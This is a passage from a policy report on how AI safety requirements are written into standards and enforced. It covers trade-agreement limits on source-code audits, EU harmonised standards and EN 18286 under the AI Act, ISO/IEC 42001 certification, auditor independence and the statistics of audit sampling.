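| USMCA, between the United States, Mexico and Canada (2020) | Source code and algorithms expressed in it | A regulator or court can demand them for a specific investigation, inspection or examination |
| EU–New Zealand trade agreement (2024) | Source code | Regulators, courts and conformity assessment bodies can check compliance before or after sale |

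Canada and Japan both belong to the CPTPP. Canada's fracture test does not conflict with it, because the tester needs only a machine and a set of X-rays. In this respect, product tests have a considerable advantage over inspections of how the software works.

An audit that examines source code needs more care. Suppose a law required every AI developer to give its source code to a private auditor before release. The EU–New Zealand exception would probably cover an auditor that acts as a conformity assessment body. The USMCA exception would fit poorly, because it refers to regulators and courts, and a routine check of every product would not easily count as a "specific" investigation. Under the CPTPP, the government might have to rely on general exceptions for matters such as safety and prove that it needed the code.

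Source code also tells an auditor less about AI than about ordinary software. A neural network's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, the millions or billions of numbers it acquires in training. The source-code clauses do not mention weights. A company might argue that weights are part of an algorithm, which the USMCA protects, but they aren't instructions that a programmer wrote. Until a tribunal decides, a drafter could ask for access in stages:

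> The provider shall give the auditor the means to test the system and the records of its training. The regulator may demand source code if the auditor shows that these are not enough to establish whether the system complies. Everyone who sees the code shall keep it confidential.

This wording follows the approach of the final AI Act, and it fits the USMCA better because the regulator makes the demand in a particular case. No worldwide rule covers the subject. Azevedo reports that participants in the WTO's e-commerce talks left source code unresolved after the United States withdrew support for the proposed provisions.

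### What trade deals promise on AI

Trade agreements that mention AI require very little. Li and Tanita (2025), in *AI-Related Disciplines*, found five with specific AI provisions, signed between 2020 and 2022. Four involve Singapore, and the fifth is between Britain and New Zealand. The provisions are 150 to 350 words long, and none defines AI. The countries agree to promote ethical frameworks, consider international principles and exchange information. The agreement between Britain and Singapore also mentions cooperation on industry-led technical standards. Nobody could use such language to strike down Canada's rule or to make another country adopt a similar one.

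Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, sees the WTO's binding rules and dispute system as its advantage. Soft language may be better for a strict safety clause, because a binding AI chapter that Canada, Japan and the United States negotiated today could easily include a duty to accept ISO/IEC 42001 certificates.

Recent deals on other subjects could have a greater effect. In a framework announced in July 2025, Indonesia agreed to accept medical devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised. The FDA has authorised many devices that use AI to read scans, so an American fracture detector could enter Indonesia based on the FDA's review. In August 2025 the EU and the United States said they intended to recognise each other's car standards, which could affect driver-assistance software. The EU and Singapore signed a digital trade agreement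 in May 2025 that restricts demands for source code.

Accepting a foreign review is sensible if it protects people equally well, and the TBT Agreement encourages it. But accepting one trading partner's review for political reasons invites a legal challenge. If Canada let American machines skip the test on the 299 fractures because of a trade deal, Japan could demand the same treatment under Article 2.1, which also bans discrimination between foreign countries. Canada could defend the difference if the FDA's review were as demanding as its own test. Otherwise it might have to exempt everyone or test the American machines too.

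### Do weak standards become a ceiling?

The fear is that SC 42 will agree on a weak standard and trade law will then stop any country from requiring more. This fear has a real basis, because governments "shall" use relevant international standards, only governments that follow them closely get the presumption, and Article 2.4 does not mention an insufficient level of protection as a reason to depart from them. A small country's lawyers might advise against a strict limit just because defending it would be expensive.

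The case law gives governments more room to be strict. In *US–Tuna II*, the Appellate Body accepted that a country sets its own level of protection when it adopts a measure, and it compared Mexico's alternative with the level the United States had chosen. Under *EC–Sardines*, the complainant bears the burden of proof, so it has to show that the weaker standard can achieve the level of protection the country chose, and ISO/IEC 42001 can't achieve the level Canada wants.

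SC 42's current documents also do little to cap national requirements, because they contain so few limits. A standard that lets each company choose its acceptable risk doesn't bar governments from choosing it instead. The risk of a trade challenge would increase if the committee agreed on a lax number. In the voting example from the previous section, the strictest halt time that could pass was 30 seconds. Suppose SC 42 published that figure and Britain then required two seconds. British law would ban a machine that takes ten seconds to halt, even though the international standard allows it, much as the EU banned a name that Codex allowed. Britain could still argue that 30 seconds is ineffective for machines working next to people, but it would have to explain why dozens of countries had thought it adequate.

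BSI might therefore do better with no number than with a very lax one. If it can't avoid a lax figure, it should ask for a sentence in the scope such as "This document sets a maximum stopping time, and some uses need a shorter one." A stricter national rule would then be consistent with the standard.

*Trade Rules for Industry 4.0* (2021) offers a milder defence of trade law, arguing that the TBT Agreement helps countries avoid unnecessary divergence while keeping their right to regulate. The argument is more convincing for definitions and test methods than for limits.

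No WTO ruling has applied these rules to an AI safety law. Even for ordinary products, Lachmann counts 57 disputes that involved the TBT Agreement, of which only 11 led to findings under it. A new case might not reach a final ruling. The Appellate Body stopped hearing appeals in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members, and Lachmann still described it as disabled in December 2025. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, and because the Appellate Body can't hear the case, the panel's ruling is left without legal force.

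Canada, Japan, China, the EU and some other members have agreed to use arbitration for appeals instead, but the United States has not. Japan could therefore get a final ruling against Canada, and China could get one against the EU over the AI Act. If Canada lost, it would have to change the rule within a reasonable time or risk higher tariffs on its exports. It would not normally owe compensation for past sales.

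The United States is more likely to object by threatening tariffs than by filing a WTO complaint. In February 2025, President Trump told officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes and regulations burden American companies. A government facing that threat may drop a safety limit that it could have defended successfully before a WTO panel.

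## Giving the requirement legal force through European harmonised standards

The EU has tied technical standards to AI law more closely than any other government. Its method dates from 1985, when it decided to keep technical detail out of product laws. Legislators set "essential requirements" and leave standards bodies to work out how to meet them. Each requirement states the result a product must achieve or the hazard its maker must address. If the European Commission approves the resulting standard, companies that follow it gain a legal advantage.

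The method has been slow for AI. The Commission first asked for standards in May 2023. By late October 2026 it had approved one, EN 18286, which covers quality management.

### From the law to the presumption of conformity

BSI's two-second halt would belong under Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight. Under that article, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able, as appropriate, to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article sets no time limit. BSI is still a member of CEN, so it could propose one, and the clause would go through these steps:

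1. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard on human oversight, and they accept the request.
2. JTC 21 drafts the standard and adds an annex, known as Annex Z, that matches its clauses to the parts of the law they support.
3. The national standards bodies vote.
4. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and its own request.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.
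6. From then on, if a system halts within two seconds, authorities must presume that it meets the part of Article 14 that the clause covers.

The two-second limit would still not be compulsory. A rival whose system takes five seconds could sell it, but would have to show in some other way that five seconds is fast enough. This is weaker than a ban on slow systems, but it gives the regulator a benchmark.

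A weak clause gives the same legal advantage as a strict one. If JTC 21 changed "two seconds" to "promptly", a company whose system takes 30 seconds could also claim the presumption, and an authority that disagreed would have to prove its case.

The European Commission can reject a standard but can't rewrite it. Seven of its officials are registered as observers in JTC 21, where they explain what the AI Act requires, but the Commission says they take no part in drafting. Their presence saves time later, because when the Commission relied on outside consultants to check standards, it often discovered defects only after the committee had finished.

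### Remedies for an inadequate standard

An EU government or the European Parliament can file a formal objection to a harmonised standard, arguing that it does not fully satisfy the law. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it. In 2015 it restricted the citation of a standard on earth-moving machinery, withholding the presumption of conformity from part of the text on how well excavator drivers can see around them. A consumer group can't file an objection itself, so it would have to persuade a government or the Parliament to file one.

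A formal objection works best when the law is precise. If a standard on human oversight omitted the stop button, an objector could cite the text of Article 14. If the standard allowed a system 30 seconds to stop, the objector would have to argue about what a "safe state" requires, because the law sets no time limit.

The other remedy is for the Commission to write common specifications itself. The AI Act lets it do so if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, provided no suitable standard is about to appear. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as a harmonised standard. They are also harder to ignore, because a company that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

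The standards bodies have missed their deadlines, but the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications. It preferred standards because they reflect the state of the art and a consensus between industry and society. In the meantime it would issue guidance, which gives no presumption of conformity, and it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. The argument for standards is reasonable, but the Commission's reluctance to write specifications weakens its bargaining position. A company that dislikes a strict draft has less reason to compromise if it doubts that the Commission would ever write a stricter text itself.

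### What two court judgments changed

The first judgment arose from a dispute over whether crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt met the required standard. James Elliott Construction had used the stone under a youth centre in Dublin, and the building cracked. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU's Court of Justice could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private organisation. In October 2016 the Court of Justice answered that it could, because a cited harmonised standard forms part of EU law.

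The EU Court of Justice can settle what a vague clause in a harmonised AI standard means. Suppose a standard requires "suitable" test limits, and a regulator and a company disagree about whether a limit of 20% wrongful rejections is suitable for a hiring tool. A national court could refer the question to the Court of Justice. But the Court can only interpret the standard's wording. It can't add a number that the standards committee left out, and an answer would take years.

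The Court also held that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding the contract dispute. A company that follows a harmonised AI standard could therefore still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer.

The judgment also changed the Commission's behaviour. The Court had based its answer partly on the Commission's detailed monitoring of the process, so the Commission then had to provide that level of monitoring. It revised its template for requests, wrote guidance for officials who check standards, and began citing standards through legal decisions instead of simple notices. These changes make it harder for an empty standard to gain legal force, but they probably also slow approval.

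In the second case, two non-profits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, most of them on toy safety. The Commission refused on copyright grounds. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people need to be able to read the law.

A trade union that wants to know what makers of hiring software must do can now ask the Commission for EN 18286 instead of buying it. However, the Commission does not extend this right to drafts and minutes, so the union gets the text too late to influence it.

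### Two requests and two missed deadlines

The first request, made in May 2023, had a deadline of April 2025. The committee had to start from a proposal for the AI Act because the Act did not reach its final form until mid-2024. In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays.

In February 2025 the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found that the technical requirements lacked detail. It also found problems with the structure and scope of the standards and with how they fitted together. These problems can leave an obligation with no effect. Suppose a standard on bias requires a company to keep differences between groups within the limits set by its risk management, and the risk management standard refers the company back to the standard on bias. The company could follow both standards even though neither sets a limit.

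The European Commission tried to prevent this in its second request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). Drafters may not claim that a clause covers a legal requirement if it merely refers to another standard that addresses the requirement, and they should avoid long chains of references. A standard that covers a requirement only in part has to list the gaps in its Annex Z. The Commission also told the committee not to base its work on ISO or IEC standards unless they are compatible with the Act's definitions and objectives.

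The new deadline was 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the request. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) confirms that CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline too. The request expires on 28 February 2027, so the Commission will probably have to extend it.

The Commission asked for detailed specifications and, "where applicable", test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". On accuracy, the standards must require providers to "select, declare, and reliably measure" their own metrics and levels. They must include metrics for measuring particular kinds of system against defined levels only "where justified". The AI Act itself requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy. If the accuracy standard sets no pass marks, it would be unfair to blame JTC 21 alone, because the obligation was already partly vague and the Commission mostly didn't ask for pass marks.

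### Speeding up the drafts

The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC met in mid-October 2025 and adopted what they called an exceptional package. In CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they set out the new route for six of the most delayed drafts:

1. A small group of experts who were already active in the work finishes the draft.
2. The working group receives it for information and final comments.
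3. The draft goes to the public enquiry.
4. If the enquiry result is positive, the members skip the Formal Vote and the standard goes to publication.
5. The committee deals with the enquiry comments in the next version.

The last step matters most for a safety clause. Suppose ANEC, the European consumer organisation, finds during the enquiry that a draft on bias requires companies to measure differences between groups but sets no limit on them. Normally the committee could change the text before the final vote. On the fast route, if the national bodies approve the draft, the committee cannot address ANEC's comment until the second edition. Meanwhile, if the Commission cites the first edition, companies can use it to claim the presumption of conformity.

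*Speed vs Safety* (2025), a note by the international law firm CMS, reported that several committee members objected to the measures, warning that they could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. According to CMS, the fast-tracked drafts concern the trustworthiness of high-risk systems, datasets and bias, which are some of the subjects where agreement had been hardest to reach.

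CEN and CENELEC replied that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, and that the enquiry stays open to everyone. They described the package as temporary. The package might help a strict clause survive, since a small group has fewer members who can weaken it. But that depends on who is in the group, and a group under pressure to finish will be tempted to drop whatever is still disputed.

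The pressure continued at a plenary meeting in Copenhagen. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported in December that members there saw a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments, though its dates could still change. Time limits favour those who are content with the existing draft, because an unresolved comment leaves it unchanged.

### The law waits for the standards

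Companies were due to meet the high-risk requirements from August 2026, with almost no standards to follow. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements three and a half weeks before they were due to apply.

| High-risk AI system | Example | Original date | New date | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used for a purpose listed in Annex III of the AI Act | Hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
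| Part of a product covered by EU product law | Software in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

The regulation lists delayed standards as one of several causes. Guidance, common specifications, national authorities and the bodies that check compliance were also delayed. A complete set of standards in August 2026 would not have solved all of these problems.

The new dates are fixed, so the duties take effect even if JTC 21 delivers nothing more, unless legislators postpone them again. In November 2025, the Commission had proposed starting the duties once it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or on the same dates at the latest, so the timing would have depended partly on JTC 21's progress.

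The delay also exempts more systems. If a company first sells a hiring tool on 1 December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. AI companies update their products often, so many will lose this exemption fairly quickly. But the exemption gives companies a reason to release a system just before the deadline and then leave it unchanged, and an old system may be less safe than an updated one.

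The most important change for BSI's halt clause is that legislators took AI in machines such as warehouse robots out of the AI Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2028. In the meantime, manufacturers can use the AI Act's harmonised standards, so a two-second limit written by JTC 21 could still be used for robots.

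Under the regulation, the Commission should also request standards that combine the AI Act's requirements with those of the laws for particular products. These could contain the numerical limits that a general standard lacks, such as a limit on missed fractures in X-rays. But they are supposed to build on general standards only after the Commission has cited them, so most will have to wait.

### What EN 18286 requires

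EN 18286 was the first standard to complete the process. The formal vote closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates its adoption to 12 July and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October, about 41 months after the first request.

JTC 21 wrote it because the Commission had ruled out ISO/IEC 42001. CEN-CENELEC published the full draft for the enquiry in October 2025, and the committee could still change details before the vote. Under that draft, a company that sells hiring software has to:

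1. treat "quality" as compliance with the AI Act and not as customer satisfaction;
2. decide, for each essential requirement, whether to follow a cited standard, a common specification or another solution;
3. provide objective evidence if it chooses another solution;
4. turn the law into requirements for its software that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate;
5. write reproducible tests with limits for an acceptable result;
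6. finish validating the software before selling it;
7. monitor the software after sale and report serious incidents;
8. tell the authorities and its customers about any failure to conform, and about what it has done in response, such as a recall.

The draft also uses the Act's definition of risk, so possible profits don't count. To judge how severe a harm is, a company has to consider whether it is irreversible and whether it affects children.

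The European standard's testing and validation duties are its largest improvement on ISO/IEC 42001, because a company can't opt out of them by justifying the omission. Suppose a company decides that its software may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants, and a test shows 8%. Selling the software anyway would breach the European standard, which requires the company to verify that each system meets its specifications.

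However, the company chose the 5% limit itself and could have chosen 10%. It may not even need to set a number, because the draft calls for "numerical limits, ranges or other suitable and verifiable measures". The testing clauses also do not rule out raising the limit after seeing the result. Rules on version control would at least leave a record of the change for an auditor to question.

The weakest clauses concern the people AI systems affect. A provider "should consider consultation with interested parties regarding fundamental rights", which is only a recommendation to consider it. The same part of the text includes a more strongly worded example about hiring systems, for which "it is essential to consult workers and workers' representatives". But an example can't create a requirement, so a company that never consults workers can still conform. The clause on environmental harm is also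 entirely advisory.

### EN 18286 and the five questions

The table applies the test for a safety requirement to both management-system standards.

| Question | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286, public draft |
|---|---|---|
| Is it mandatory for anyone claiming to conform? | Yes, but the company can justify leaving out controls | Yes, except for consultation, the environment and some other matters |
| Does it bind the product? | No | Only indirectly, through requirements the company sets for each system |
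| Who sets the acceptable risk? | The company | The company, within whatever limits the law sets |
| Is there a repeatable test with a pass mark? | No | The company must write one |
| Could an outsider show a breach? | Yes, with access to the records | Yes, and authorities can demand the records |

Some clauses of EN 18286 are therefore safety requirements, and they are stronger than those in ISO/IEC 42001. They come close to the process duty suggested earlier for general-purpose models, since the company has to state a limit and must not sell a system that fails it. But they don't require publication, so auditors and authorities can see the results while a rejected job applicant or a rival company can't, and outsiders can't easily compare different companies' limits.

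Article 17 of the AI Act regulates the provider's organisation, so EN 18286, which supports it, has to do the same. A 5% limit for hiring software would not have belonged in the standard, so its absence does not show that JTC 21 removed a product requirement. EN 18286 is also only weak evidence that product requirements can get through the standardisation process, because nobody tried to include one.

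A company that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with Article 17, on quality management. It still has to show that its software is accurate, robust and open to human oversight, and so far no cited standard helps with that. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore overstates the legal effect with the claim that "This standard changes everything." ANEC, a consumer organisation, also took a favourable view. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC's experts contributed from the beginning, and consumers will get stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. ANEC's support suggests that the standard was not written for industry's convenience, but this evidence is weaker because ANEC helped develop the standard.

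### The drafts that will test product requirements

The remaining standards cover the essential requirements, so they are a better test. Portail Qualité listed all the numbered drafts in the table below as under development in July 2026, and none had reached the Official Journal by late October. The right-hand column gives invented examples of clauses that would show that a product requirement had survived.

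| Subject | Draft | Stage in 2026 | A clause to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry from May | A ban on selling a system that exceeds its stated risk limit |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | At enquiry by June | A list of events that every system must record |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | In development | A maximum time for a system to stop |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development | A set of attacks that the system must withstand |
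| Data | prEN 18284 | In development | A maximum share of wrong labels in the data |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | In development | A maximum difference in error rates between groups |
| Robustness | Not in Portail Qualité's list | Project dated from August | A maximum loss of accuracy under poor conditions |

The risk management draft is the most advanced of the drafts that matter for all the others, and it doesn't look promising on this point. According to the abstract published by DIN, it still lets the provider decide what level of risk is acceptable. EN 18286 takes the same approach, requiring that risks remain "acceptable as determined by the provider's AI risk management system" when a provider reviews a change to its system. Because both standards leave the decision to the provider, they can't produce a common limit, so any limit will have to come from the standards on particular properties.

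Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 15% of qualified women. If the standard only explains how to measure this gap, the company can conform by reporting that it is five percentage points. If the standard sets a maximum of three points, the company has to improve the tool or go without the presumption of conformity. The draft's title refers to "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias", which could describe either kind of standard.

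A single limit for every high-risk system would make little sense, since a gap that might be tolerable in one use could be disastrous in another. The Commission's request allows specifications for particular sectors, and it mentions biometric systems, such as face recognition, as a possible subject for their own. A drafter who wants a numerical limit should start with these systems, because laboratories already run the necessary tests, measuring how often face recognition confuses two people.

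The work on accuracy and robustness seems to be furthest behind. An earlier version of Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act* showed two connected drafts, one on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the other on accuracy and robustness. By July 2026 the committee had split the first into three, and transparency had the part number previously used for accuracy and robustness. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 still referred readers to the old number for advice on testing accuracy. This small slip shows how hard it is to keep ten subjects consistent while the committee is rearranging them. Splitting the work lets the committee finish easier subjects first, but it leaves the subjects that most need pass marks until last, when the pressure to publish something will be greatest.

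### General-purpose models and the code of practice

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The Act would give a presumption of conformity to companies that follow harmonised standards for these models, but the European Parliament found that the Commission had still not requested any such standards by October 2026. The Commission points companies to a code of practice instead.

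Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the code in less than a year, with comments from about a thousand participants, and published it in July 2025. No national standards body voted on it. A company that signs the safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, agrees to define in advance the level of risk it will accept, to test the model against those criteria, and to report to the Commission's AI Office. It must not release the model if the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria.

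These commitments resemble the testing duties in EN 18286, since in both the company sets the limit and then has to respect it. The code is more specific about the hazards, which include help with biological weapons and loss of human control. As with EN 18286, officials get much more information than the public, who may see only a summary.

The code's legal force is weaker. Companies choose whether to sign, and Meta declined in 2025. A signatory can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance, but the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744 describe the legal effect of such codes as limited and confirm that they give no presumption of conformity. The regulation also removed the Commission's power to approve a code through a binding act, which could have applied the code to companies that hadn't signed.

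A strict clause is easier to get into the code than into a harmonised standard, because the code's drafters didn't need the support of dozens of national delegations and could revise a draft within weeks. But it is also easier to undo there, because the Commission chose the drafters, and a future Commission that cared less about safety could choose different ones.

### Does the delay show that substance is being defended?

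There is some evidence that JTC 21 cares about more than finishing its standards. The long dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 ended with a separate European standard that uses the Act's definition of risk, although adopting the international standard would have been a shortcut. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024) reported that JTC 21 had also declined to develop two key AI Act standards on other subjects jointly with ISO and IEC. Joint development might have saved time and work and promoted international unity, but it would have given SC 42's members a say in how Europe carried out its own law.

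The schedule also explains part of the delay. The first deadline was shorter than the average drafting time, and the second allowed ten weeks. EN 18286 took about 38 months from request to adoption, compared with a European average of 31 or 32 months for ordinary drafting. That is slow, but it does not mean the process failed, since the subject was new and the law was still changing.

The February 2025 review is the best evidence against the view that the committee spent its time defending precise requirements. Such requirements should have appeared in the drafts, but 21 months after the first request, the Commission complained that the drafts lacked detail. The delay has protected the Act's definitions and its focus on people who might be harmed. Neither the draft of EN 18286 nor the risk management draft sets a numerical limit, so there is no public sign that the delay has protected one.

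The European method has kept out an unsuitable international standard, and the Commission can still refuse a vague one. It has been much less successful at producing precise requirements, partly because the law and the Commission's request call for so few. A drafter who wants to keep the two-second halt would do better to get it into that request or the law than to hope JTC 21 will add it.

The fixed dates will put more strain on the method. If the standards on accuracy, bias and human oversight are still missing in December 2027, companies will have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" means, and regulators and courts will have to judge their answers. Companies that want certainty therefore have a good reason to help finish the drafts, but those that would prefer another postponement have a reason not to, and they know that legislators have already granted one.

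## Verifying that companies meet the requirement

Suppose BSI's two-second halt clause appears in a published standard. A company that wants to tell customers its warehouse robots comply can time how long they take to halt, or pay an outside firm to do it. But most AI standards regulate how a company works, and checking that is slower and less conclusive than timing a robot.

### Who does the checking

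In a self-declaration, the robot maker tests its own product and signs a statement. In certification, an independent firm, called a certification body, checks the product and issues a certificate. In accreditation, an accreditor checks whether the certification body is competent and impartial, but doesn't certify the robots itself. Kuch and Kirmes both work for Germany's national accreditor and write from its viewpoint. Their paper, *AI Certification*, explains that accreditation lets WTO members recognise each other's results, which is how Canada could trust a Japanese laboratory to run its fracture test.

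Anthropic's certification to ISO/IEC 42001, SC 42's management-system standard, followed a typical chain. Schellman issued the certificate, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) had accredited Schellman (Anthropic, 2025). Unaccredited firms also sell certificates, so a buyer should look for the accreditor's name.

The AI Act relies heavily on self-declaration. A company that sells hiring software checks its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the software before sale. If the company's declaration is wrong, the error may go unnoticed until an authority, a customer or a rejected applicant investigates. Outside checks apply mainly to some biometric systems and to AI in products that already need them, such as many medical devices. For a biometric system, the outside body audits the company's quality management and inspects the technical documentation.

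### Who pays the auditor

A company that wants a certificate normally chooses and pays its certification body. Certification bodies in turn pay their accreditor, and ANAB, one such accreditor, includes ISO/IEC 42001 in its fee schedule. ISO/IEC 17021-1, which sets the general rules for certification bodies, requires them to show that financial pressure doesn't compromise their impartiality. But the client and the auditor both know that a client who dislikes a strict auditor can switch to another certification body.

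The best evidence on this problem comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013). Under the normal system, each plant hired and paid its own auditor. For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate readings.

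Auditors under the normal system often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new arrangement made auditors 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The more honest audits also led plants to reduce their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations.

An AI regulator could copy the random assignment and the central fund. The repeat measurements would be harder to copy for ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limit and requires no particular measurement. A second auditor could disagree with the first about whether a risk assessment was thorough, and neither could be proved wrong. The outside auditors promised in the White House accord would face the same problem if each company sets its own minimum.

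### What ISO/IEC 42006 requires of certifiers

SC 42 has written rules for the firms that certify AI management systems. ISO (2025) published them in July 2025 as ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1. India's accreditor, NABCB, reproduces many clauses from both documents in its checklist for applicants, *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026). The table shows the main requirements that ISO/IEC 42006 adds.

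| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Independence | The certifier may not advise its clients on AI, information security, data protection or risk management, or carry out their internal audits |
| Experience | Each auditor needs at least four years' work in IT or data protection, and at least one year related to AI |
| Training | Each auditor needs at least 24 hours of relevant training, plus ten audit days or three management-system audits in the past five years |
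| Subcontracting | The certifier may not outsource the audit to another organisation |
| Access | The client must disclose in advance what it won't show, such as source code or raw data |
| Insurance | The certifier needs liability cover, or an equivalent, in proportion to its clients' turnover |
| Certificate | It must identify the version of the client's list of controls and state that it does not authorise product labels |

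A mandatory annex also covers ISO/IEC's method for calculating how long an audit must last. SC 42 was therefore able to agree on firm numbers for auditors, but it has not set any for the AI systems they examine.

The access rule is stronger than it looks, because a certifier that decides it can't do an adequate audit without the withheld material must refuse to start until the client provides access. Trade agreements that restrict governments' demands for source code are less of an obstacle here, because the company has asked for the audit. But the certifier itself decides whether it needs the material, and it loses a fee if it refuses the audit.

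One year of AI-related work is not much preparation for judging a frontier developer's safety tests. ISO/IEC 42006 partly makes up for this by letting a team pool its technical knowledge and requiring the team as a whole to be able to trace signs of serious harm to a fault in the management system. Some well-known certificates, including Anthropic's, also predate the standard.

### What happens during the audit

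The first audit has two stages. In stage 1, the auditors study the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for stage 2. This visit usually lasts two days, according to the *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* from LRQA, a British certifier. In stage 2, the auditors interview staff, watch people work and read records to check whether the management system works and whether the company follows its own policies, objectives and procedures. The certificate lasts three years, with a smaller surveillance audit in each of the first two years and a recertification audit before it expires.

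A company can receive its certificate before correcting minor faults if the certifier has accepted its plan to correct them, but it must correct major faults first. People who did not take part in the audit then decide whether to issue the certificate.

When an auditor discovers an immediate and significant danger, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires the lead auditor to tell the client and, if possible, the certification body, which can change or end the audit. The rule doesn't require anyone to inform the regulator, and the certification body must keep its findings confidential unless the law or a contract provides otherwise. If an auditor noticed that a hospital's scheduling system was postponing urgent operations, patients might never hear about it.

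### What one developer's certificate covers

According to OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page, the company's ISO/IEC 42001 management system covers the AI it makes and supplies to consumers and businesses, including the models themselves. This scope is broad, but read literally, it leaves out OpenAI's own use of AI, for example if its managers used an AI tool to choose whom to hire.

Suppose a hospital is considering a chatbot from OpenAI and wants to know what the certificate tells it.

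| The hospital's question | Does the certificate answer it? |
|---|---|
| Does the company have an AI policy and a process for assessing risks? | Yes |
| Has an outsider checked that the company follows its process? | Yes, for the evidence the auditors examined |
| How much risk does the company accept? | No |
| Which controls did the company leave out? | No, the hospital would have to ask for the statement of applicability |
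| How often does the chatbot give dangerous medical advice? | No |
| Does the chatbot comply with the law? | No |

ISO/IEC 17021-1 includes a note that a management-system audit "is not a legal compliance audit". OpenAI lists its management-system certificate under the heading "Our accreditations", though it is a certification. The mistake is common and probably harmless, but a customer could think that an official body had approved the company.

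Other scopes are narrower. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that its certificate covered four named AI services, which did not include Rekognition, its image analysis service. According to Gauthier and Leist's *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*, IBM's certificate covers the management system for its Granite language models. TechRepublic's *IBM Releases Open-Source Granite 4.0 Generative AI* then reported that the models themselves "are ISO 42001 certified". The rule against product labels should prevent this confusion between the management system and the models, but it binds certifiers and their clients, not journalists.

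IBM's ISO/IEC 42001 certification took less than three months, and the auditors found no failures. Amazon's first surveillance audit, in November 2025, also had no findings. Both companies may have excellent procedures, but each set its own criteria for acceptable risk. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* page, which advertises Google's own certificate, states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the products are safe.

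Some certifiers are frank about these limits. In its *Certificate* for Google's quality management system, issued under a different standard (ISO 9001), EY CertifyPoint explains that the document is "not meant to express any form of assurance on the performance" of the company, because auditors examine only a sample.

### What a sample can miss

Suppose a bank uses 200 AI systems, and 10 of them (5%) breach the standard because nobody ever assessed their impact on customers. An auditor picks 10 systems at random. Each has a 95% chance of being in order, so the chance that all 10 are in order is roughly:

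0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

The auditor therefore has a 60% chance of finding nothing wrong. The exact figure for this bank is 59%, because each system the auditor removes from the pool slightly changes the odds for the next. The table uses the simple formula, which ignores this effect, for other breach rates.

| Share of systems in breach | Chance that 10 random systems reveal no breach | Systems needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
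|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 10% | 35% | 29 |
| 20% | 11% | 14 |

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every breach. If the auditor notices only half of them, perhaps because the paperwork looks convincing, the chance of missing a 5% breach rate rises to 78%. If the bank chooses the ten systems, it can make sure the auditor finds nothing.

Repeated audits are more likely to find the problem. If the auditor draws ten new systems in each of the two following years and the bank has fixed nothing, the chance of missing the problem all three times falls to about 21%. Customers would still have relied on the certificate for up to two years before a later audit found the problem.

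Choosing systems by risk helps more. Suppose eight of the ten faulty systems are among the bank's 40 most dangerous. An auditor who draws the whole sample from those 40 has only an 8% chance of missing all the faults. This approach is sensible if the bank has ranked its systems honestly, but even an honest bank may have underestimated a system's risk for the same reason it never assessed the system properly.

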